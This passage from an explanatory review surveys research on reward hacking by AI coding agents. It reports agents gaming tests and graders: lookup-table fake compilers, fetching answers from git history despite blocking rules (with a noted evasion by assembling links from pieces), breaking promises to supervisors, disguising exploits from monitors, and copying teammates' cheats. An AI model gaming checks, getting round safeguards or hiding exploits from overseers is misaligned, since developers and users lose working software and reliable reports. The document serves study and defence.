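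Coding agents find other exploits, and several developers have reported nearly the same ones. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that looked up the fix in a project's version history, downloaded the original source code from GitHub, or got it through Python's package installer. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents also copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. In one case in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the model decided to fetch the relevant files from the latest version of a plotting library.

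These reports support Gui's suspicion that agents learned where to look for fixes in training environments that contained the answers.

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team closed the usual routes by removing later versions of each project and the project's link to GitHub. Late in training, agents began trying to restore the link or download the history with other commands. The team had not seen earlier reports of this behaviour. It could not cut off the network because agents needed it for legitimate work such as installing packages.

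The team then added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code project and a word such as "git" or "curl", and shows the agent a message about what it may not do. After reading transcripts, the team concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the exploits. This is encouraging, but one can easily imagine a command that evades the rule by assembling the link from pieces. An agent that learns why each command failed would also find such a gap more easily.

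The model became more persistent during the same training. Its average run grew from 50 turns to 130, even with the blocking rule in place. Longer runs were probably useful for difficult bugs, but they also give an agent more chances to get around a rule if honest work fails.

### Comparing models before and after training

Most developers don't publish what happens during training, but outsiders can compare released models from before and after it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models in their eight settings. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the specification more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%.

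The smallest increase came from a pair of OLMo models. Before reinforcement learning, the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained that way, so it may have picked up some of their habits. The other three increases were all at least 56%.

Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. These models had trained heavily on code and mathematics, so the difference fits the idea that they had learned particular coding exploits. Ability also played a part, since some of the earlier models made too little progress on the data-entry task to exploit it.

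The simplest settings better indicate a model's inclination to exploit. In one, the model reads in its prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In another, the model must choose between a bad action with a high reward and a good action without one. Neither requires search or skill. Averaged over the models, exploitation rose in seven of the eight settings, so it rose in at least one of these two.

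The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from training rewarding specific exploits and how much came from the general style of reasoning it teaches. After training, models more often mentioned facts that made an exploit possible, such as a checker's failure to read the content of an answer. But the earlier models may have noticed the same facts without writing them down.

Reasoning effort had a much weaker effect. More effort should have made a large difference if agents found most exploits by thinking hard during a run. All six models exploited more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error ranges overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. Both Claude models reached their highest exploitation rate, or tied it, with reasoning switched off.

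This suggests that many exploits need little deliberation, as you would expect if training had already made them habits. But the researchers deliberately chose exploits that weaker models could carry out, so more reasoning could not help much. The result may not hold for a checker with a well-hidden flaw.

The difference between DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (13.9%) in Thaman's benchmark is much larger. Both models started from the same base model, but DeepSeek refined V3 mainly with worked examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to produce R1-Zero. The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four kinds of task, so no single kind explains it.

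However, the two models' training differed entirely after the base model, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. R1-Zero also lacked the examples of good behaviour that might have restrained it. Thaman found a difference in the same direction among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but those models differ in even more ways.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a high exploit rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also trained with it, and they had no recorded exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. What the checker rewards and what else the developers train for probably matter more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

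### A growing preference for the grader

Training might teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and then do it. This strategy is more general than a list of exploits, and a model that follows it will score well in almost any environment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tracked o3's preference for what its grader rewards over a training run that included no safety training.

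The researchers took copies of the model from different points in the training run and fine-tuned them on invented documents. For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For others, they said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

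| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. A similar pattern appeared in a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

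To test whether the later copies had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers gave other copies documents about harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They compared the influence of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law across 14 coding evaluations. The grader's influence grew during training relative to that of the other three, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. Better absorption of the documents should have affected all the comparisons.

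The evidence comes from one run of one model, and the trend was weak or mixed in some of the evaluations. Safety training might also have reversed it. But the result is worrying because this tendency could carry over to checkers the model has never encountered. A memorised exploit works only where the same flaw exists, but a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards may study any checker.

Learning a single exploit seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues put both through the same procedure, using documents that never mentioned test editing. In gpt-oss-120b, the grader's supposed preference then shifted a simple coding-style choice by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points in the original model.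 The increase was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

### Training can also end a search too early

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model better at searching. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid-based games. Each game has a visible score that serves as the training reward, and some also have a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

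In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing certain tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over a single tile. They ended with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned roughly 45 to 50 on both, so the exploit did worse even on the visible score.

The models settled on it because it was the first strategy that worked. GRPO compares a model's attempts only with one another, and the models never happened to complete a lap. Each group in this study contained only four attempts, so a strategy that the model tried 1% of the time would have appeared in about 4% of groups.

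The researchers tried several ways to encourage exploration. In Absent Supervisor, where taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present, prompting the model to consider unexplored areas delayed its use of the shortcut but did not prevent it. Showing the model more of its own past moves made no difference. A small bonus for less predictable text had no useful effect, and a larger one made the model incoherent.

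Training can turn a mistake into a habit. In another game, several models mistook water for the goal. Stepping into the water ended the game and lost them fewer points than wandering around, so training rewarded the mistake. The largest model found the real goal in one run, but not in all of them.

These results suggest that outcome-based training doesn't automatically drive a model towards the best possible exploit. The models stopped at an early, obvious exploit, much as GPT-5 and smaller models committed early to mediocre solutions in JafariRaviz and colleagues' search problems. However, the original models showed no such gap between visible and hidden scores, so training still made exploitation worse even as it narrowed the search.

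An early exploit also holds a model back only while it keeps earning reward. Lyu and colleagues repeated some runs with one exploit blocked. In the two runs where they blocked the exploit that had originally become dominant, a different one did so only 10 or 20 updates later than the original had. Qwen's agents likewise switched to other methods when their usual ones were blocked. They probably had more alternatives than the models in the grid games, because a large coding model can already download a file in many ways.

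### Reducing exploitation during training

The most direct remedy is to remove flaws from training environments before a model can learn to exploit them. Thaman's hardened environment prevented most of the known kinds of exploit, but Thaman expects better models to find subtler ones. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using a separate "hack agent" to search the training environments for leaks in advance, then fixing the leaks it finds and running it again. The hack agent searches for flaws in the checker much as training would, but it may miss some that the trained model would later find.

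There may be too many environments to repair. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. They suggest choosing a training setup in which exploits take over later. Their simulator, SimHack, learned from ten runs of a smaller model and predicted the typical takeover time in new setups with an average error of 11%. Using it to choose the order of the problems let training continue 96.6% longer before exploits took over. This gives developers time to stop a run while most of the model's successes still don't rely on exploits, though it doesn't remove the flaw.

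Developers could also train on easier tasks, since exploits spread fastest when honest attempts usually fail. But a model learns little from tasks it can already do. The Qwen team filtered out overly easy problems for this reason, and anyone training a frontier agent has the same incentive.

Another option is to have a monitor read each attempt and withhold the reward if it finds an exploit. Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that models trained on coding tasks sometimes state in their written reasoning that they intend to exploit a checker, so a monitor can catch many cases. But Deng and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

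In the idealised example, suppose the monitor catches 90% of exploits that the model describes openly and 10% of those it disguises. The open version now earns an average reward of 0.1, less than the 0.2 for honest work, so training eliminates it. The disguised version earns 0.9. If the model initially uses it once in 10,000 attempts, it will use it half the time after about 132 updates, compared with 115 without the monitor. Because the monitor is now part of the checker, training selects for exploits that the monitor misses. Keeping the monitor out of the reward avoids this pressure, but developers then have to act on its warnings in some other way.

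Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model learns from exploiting its checker. During training, developers use a prompt to tell the model that exploiting the checker is acceptable, or even to ask for it. Because the exploit then follows instructions, the model should be less likely to learn to cheat when nobody has asked. This matters because what the model learns can carry over to other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to exploit coding environments also showed deception and sabotage in some other tests. Højmark and colleagues cite this study, among others, for inoculation prompting as a partial remedy.

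Højmark and colleagues also warn that the method can still produce unwanted behaviour in new situations. They cite *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which mainly warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A later prompt that resembles the training prompt might be such a trigger. Inoculation also lets the model keep practising exploits throughout training. The model may be less likely to use them afterwards, but it still can, and a user who tells it to make the tests pass by any means could get an exploit on the first try.

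## How do longer tasks and larger search budgets change the balance?

Training determines how readily a model exploits a checker, but the task and the budget determine how many chances it gets. A simple race shows how these interact. Suppose that at each step an agent finds an honest solution with probability h or an exploit with probability e, and submits whichever it finds first. Steps on which it finds neither favour neither side, so the exploit comes first with probability

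e / (h + e).

With e = 0.001, this is 2% when h = 0.05 and 33% when h = 0.002. The second figure is higher because the honest solution takes longer to find, which gives the agent more steps in which to find the exploit, not because the agent is more inclined to cheat.

If the agent can take at most n steps, the probability is multiplied by 1 − (1 − h − e)^n, the chance that it finds anything. The table gives the chance that a run ends in an exploit when e = 0.001.

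| Step limit | Easy task (h = 0.05) | Hard task (h = 0.002) | Impossible task (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 33.3% | 99.3% |

A budget 100 times larger makes almost no difference on the easy task, because the agent has usually finished long before the limit. On the hard task, it raises the chance of an exploit from 4.6% to 33.3% and the chance of an honest solution from 9% to 67%. On the impossible task, the extra steps can only produce exploits.

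Real agents can also give up. If an agent stops with probability s at each step, the chance of an exploit with an unlimited budget is e/(h + e + s). On the impossible task, s = 0.01 lowers that chance from 100% to 9%. This may be why giving agents an acceptable way to report a flawed task worked so well for GPT-5 in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

### Testing the race

The race between honest work and exploitation implies that models will exploit more when honest work gets harder and less when the exploit gets harder to find. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied both difficulties in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave models simple puzzles and access to files containing the solution and the puzzle's source code, which had a planted bug. To make honest play harder, they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more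 thoroughly. Exploitation rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles, although each combination had only ten runs.

The researchers then hid the Wordle solution in six increasingly difficult ways, from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it inside a crowded set of folders, and exploitation fell steadily as the difficulty rose. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 used the solution every time when the prompt gave its location and never otherwise, even though the next level only required an agent to list the files in its home folder and open the right one. Those two models would use an exploit but did essentially no searching for it.

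Roth, Bercovich and Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 exploited 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, which uses ordinary programming problems, they did so at most 2% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the size of the gap is consistent with agents usually finding an honest solution before an exploit when an honest solution exists.

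A more capable model may have both a higher h and a higher e, so exploits can become either more or less likely to come first. On the hard task, the exploit comes first 33% of the time. If a better model finds honest solutions ten times as fast and exploits twice as fast, that falls to 9%. If it instead finds exploits ten times as fast and honest solutions twice as fast, it rises to 71%. On an impossible task, h stays at zero, so a better model can only find exploits faster. Consistent with this, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on their impossible tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. People also tend to give better models harder work, which brings h back down.

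The assumption of constant rates is less realistic. If the chance of an exploit were small and the same at every step, about half of the first exploits would come in the first half of a run. In the command-line tasks of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of a run. Agents could find a planted folder of solutions and tests by looking around, as they often do at the start. Gui's agents, which had no such folder, usually began looking for the answer only after honest work had stalled. So e can fall after an early look around, or rise as the agent runs out of honest ideas.

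An agent's use of an exploit can also jump after its first success. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A long run with memory therefore gives an agent more time to find an exploit and more chances to repeat it.

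### Programs that pass the tests and still don't work

Another problem with long tasks is that a large program can pass every test the agent sees and still be broken. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SpecBench* on 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions, which pass all the tests, range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

Each task has visible tests, which the agent can run as often as it likes, and held-out tests, which it never sees. The visible tests check features one at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out tests combine those features, for example by joining two tables and then grouping the result. The written specification requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The researchers measure the gap:

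gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The experiments used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode with several models. Nearly all got close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely. The average gap between the two scores grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

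Code size is a rough guide, however. The fit has an R² of only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Size is also correlated with programming language, since most of the short tasks are in Python and all the long ones are in C or Go. Some tasks also have few held-out tests. The SQL database has only 11, so each one is worth nine points.

Zhao and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the trend. As a program grows, the number of ways its parts can interact grows much faster than the number of tests that check one part. A program with 10 features has 45 possible pairs of features, and one with 100 has 4,950. If the visible tests cover only single features, they check a smaller share of the program's behaviour as the program grows.

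Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. The researchers ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that measures coding ability only crudely. Still, the pattern is what you would expect if better models mainly improved at building the actual product. Switching to a cheaper model could therefore make a product much worse without changing its visible test score.

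### How a lookup table beat a compiler

The most striking exploit in the study came from a task to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex worked inside AIDE, an outer loop that keeps a tree of candidate programs, picks a promising one and has Codex redraft, debug or improve it.

At one point, the loop had a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but a later candidate was 2,900 lines long and compiled nothing. The agent had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a table. When given a program, the fake compiler looked up its output in the table and produced code that printed it.

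| Candidate | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The agent wrote both a lookup table and a real compiler, and AIDE kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. The final result depended on AIDE's selection rule as much as on the agent's tendency to cheat, since selecting by held-out score would have kept the real compiler.

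An outer loop that maximises a score also changes the race between honest solutions and exploits, because the search no longer ends when the agent finds an honest solution. Here, the honest compiler scored 53%, so the loop kept going, and an exploit could win at any later step. If each new candidate has a 1% chance of being a lookup table, the chance that at least one appears is about 10% over 10 candidates and 63% over 100. Honest progress stops an exploit from winning only if it reaches a score that the exploit can't beat.

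*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in automated research. The more attempts a system ranks, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because it was scored too generously. Some of the agents it discusses used repeated scoring more directly, submitting both possible labels for a held-out example and comparing the scores to learn which was right. An agent with 200 submissions could learn 100 labels this way. With a limit of ten submissions, it could learn only five, which would make the flaw almost useless to it.

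### More search did not close the gap

More steps did not reliably shrink the gaps in SpecBench, though they should have if the gaps came from unfinished work. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their typical gaps grew later in the search. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often got larger.

The choice of outer loop had no consistent effect. Besides AIDE, the researchers tried two loops that kept revising a single program, one of which returned the best-scoring version. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points with all three. With AIDE, Codex had its highest held-out score, but OpenCode had its largest gap. A broader search can find a better design or a better exploit, and the visible score doesn't show which it found.

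The trend is clearer in an earlier version of the study, included in the paper's appendix. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, but the speed of training a whole model with it was hidden. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

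The researchers count any visible gain without a hidden gain as reward hacking, which is too broad. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, even making it infinitely fast would speed up training by only about 1%. Some of these "hacks" may therefore have been real improvements that were too small to matter. Still, the trend shows that the visible score became a worse guide to the hidden one as the search went on.

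The researchers also asked agents to review their own history for signs of exploitation each time the visible score improved. This lowered the rate of reward hacking, by the same broad definition, from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems.

A long search can also detect when its score stops being useful. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated loop for improving a 30-billion-parameter model. In later rounds, its internal score reached record highs while performance on an external target stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The loop then began looking for changes that would lower the internal score but improve the external one. AIDE had no external measure, so it could not have detected the same problem with the fake compiler.

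### Most of the gap was not cheating

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs that missed edge cases, programs whose features worked only in isolation, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare. Missed edge cases and features that failed to work together were much more common, especially for weaker models. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but these results support a different reading.

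In a typical SQL database, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table, so a query that used both a join and grouping failed. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate.

By the definitions used here, the fake compiler is an exploit, but the database mostly is not. The agent did much of the work on the database, and its mistakes happened to be in places the visible tests didn't cover. This looks more like satisficing, since the agent worked until the tests passed and then had little reason to check whether the parts fitted together. Confusion may also have contributed if the agent lost track of how it had designed one part while writing another.

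Another compiler in the study shows how a large gap between visible and held-out scores can arise without an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 had built it under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The compiler should have rejected these programs but accepted them. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it gave the developers and the model no reason to handle invalid ones.

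The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the tests covered it. But on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and several other tasks barely changed. The researchers think the agents found some combinations too hard to get right. Better tests therefore help an agent that stopped too early, but they may do little for one that can't complete a genuine solution.

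SpecBench's main trend is thus better evidence about undetected errors than about how hard agents search for exploits. The distinction may not matter much to someone who relies on the software, because a database that fails on ordinary queries is useless either way. But it matters for predicting the effect of a larger budget, because an agent that makes honest mistakes has no tendency to seek out the inputs that would do the most damage.

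### Do agents use the budget they have?

A larger budget matters only if the agent keeps working. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle long patient-advocacy cases, each agent could take up to 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 reached the limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 actions, and none of its incomplete runs reached the limit, so it would probably gain nothing from a higher one. But another model, Inkling, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

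In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 79% of unresolved runs timed out. Agents often took many correct steps but could not turn them into a finished product before the deadline. More time might have helped, although an agent still working at the deadline may have been making little progress.

Long runs also don't necessarily lead to frequent exploitation. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of models and agent software on 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours, and the 1,300 runs averaged 27.2 million tokens each. No combination solved more than 30% of its tasks. Even with so many failures, the researchers found exploit attempts in only 13.8% of runs. Agents submitted an exploit in 10.2% of runs, and none earned a reward.

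The tasks' design probably explains part of the low rate. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had an agent look for ways to cheat on it and fixed the flaws it found. This lowers e, as hiding the Wordle solution does. Many agents also stopped early or declared a task infeasible before an exploit could succeed. The count depends on a language model's reading of very long transcripts, so it may have missed some attempts.

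These results show that total token count is a poor measure of search. An agent might use 27 million tokens to build a web server and none to look for a flaw in the tests. Several independent attempts can also find more than one long attempt does with the same total budget, as GPT-5's results in the toy search problems showed.

### How one agent's exploit becomes everyone's

When agents can see one another's work, only one of them has to find an exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

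Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. A further experiment traced the cheating in teams to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests, although Vaid describes the cheating as spontaneous. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The agents may have taken the sentence as a sign that passing the visible tests was the real goal, much as o3 favoured whatever it expected its grader to reward.

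Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

An example could spread cheating by showing agents how to do it or by suggesting that it is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat after learning of the penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

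Fitting code to one test takes a capable model very little search, so these agents probably did not need much instruction. The method would matter more for an exploit that is hard to find. Suppose each of 256 agents has a 1 in 500 chance of finding one. If they work separately, about one agent in every two such groups will use it. If they search no harder but share everything, and 94% copy what they see, the chance that at least one agent finds the exploit is still only 40%, but the average number using it rises almost 200-fold, to nearly 100 per group.

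Agents in a real organisation usually see only some of their colleagues' work. Vaid therefore built 12 networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No agent's work was labelled. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

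Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents started a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. An agent's memory of the earlier episode seems to have mattered more than the notes it passed on.

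Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. One cheater with an unlabelled submission led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheating submission, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Checking submissions against hidden tests before labelling them accepted would avoid giving cheaters this advantage.

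The results depend strongly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. However, Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7 copying exploits far more often than GPT-5.5. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they trained small open models until the models exploited their tests, then let them work with other agents. The small models led stronger commercial models to exploit tests too.

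Hu and colleagues also found that multi-agent systems that assign tasks by past success can send more work to agents that cheat, because those agents appear to be the most successful. Exploits could also survive when the system combined several agents' answers or chose among them. Adding more agents therefore doesn't guarantee that honest answers will outvote an exploit.

Both studies use tasks or models that make cheating likely. In Vaid's experiments, no correct program could pass, so an exploit was the only useful thing a teammate could share. On ordinary tasks, agents would also share honest solutions, which would raise h along with e. The danger is greatest on tasks that no agent in the group can do honestly. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also began to work together on tasks of this kind.

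### What each view predicts as budgets grow

If today's agents mostly settle for good-enough answers and fail because they are confused, larger budgets should have a limited effect on exploitation. Agents will stop early, or spend the extra steps on honest work and repeated mistakes. Longer tasks will produce more hidden defects of the kind SpecBench found, but they will be scattered across the program. Any exploits will be familiar ones that agents find quickly, and blocking them will bring lasting improvement.

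If agents search persistently for shortcuts, exploitation should keep rising with the budget wherever honest work is slow or impossible. They should also find flaws specific to a particular checker, including some that take hundreds of steps to discover. When developers block one exploit, another should replace it after a delay, and that delay should shorten as the budget grows.

The most direct test would be to run the same agents on the same impossible tasks with different step limits. Suppose 10% of runs contain an exploit after 100 steps. If the agents keep searching at the same rate, that share should rise to about 65% after 1,000 steps. If they only try a few familiar tricks at the start, it should stay near 10%. When Zhong and colleagues allowed repeated submissions, cheating rose only slightly, which looks more like the second pattern. Honest passes on the original tasks also rose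 only slightly, from 80% to 83%. But ten submissions are far fewer than the thousands of steps agents can now take.

Researchers could test larger budgets with Roth and colleagues' method of hiding a solution at different depths. With ten times the budget, a persistent searcher should find solutions that it previously missed. Kimi K2.5, which used the solution only when told where it was, might still find none. That would show that its low rate came from not looking, whereas a sudden rise in the rate would show that the budget had limited it. Raising reasoning effort is a weaker test, because a model can think longer about each step without trying anything new.

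The tasks should include easy, hard and impossible ones, each with an acceptable way to give up. Researchers could then estimate h, e and the stopping rate separately. Without those estimates, they couldn't tell whether a new model that exploits less is more honest, better at the task or quicker to quit. Only the first two would be improvements, and the reduction in exploits due to greater skill would disappear once people gave the model harder tasks.

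For outer loops, researchers would also need to keep the candidates that the loop discards. If the share of exploits stays at 1% among all candidates but rises among the winners, the loop's selection is causing the rise, and the model is searching no harder than before. If the share among all candidates rises too, the agents are learning from earlier attempts, and limiting the number of candidates will help less.
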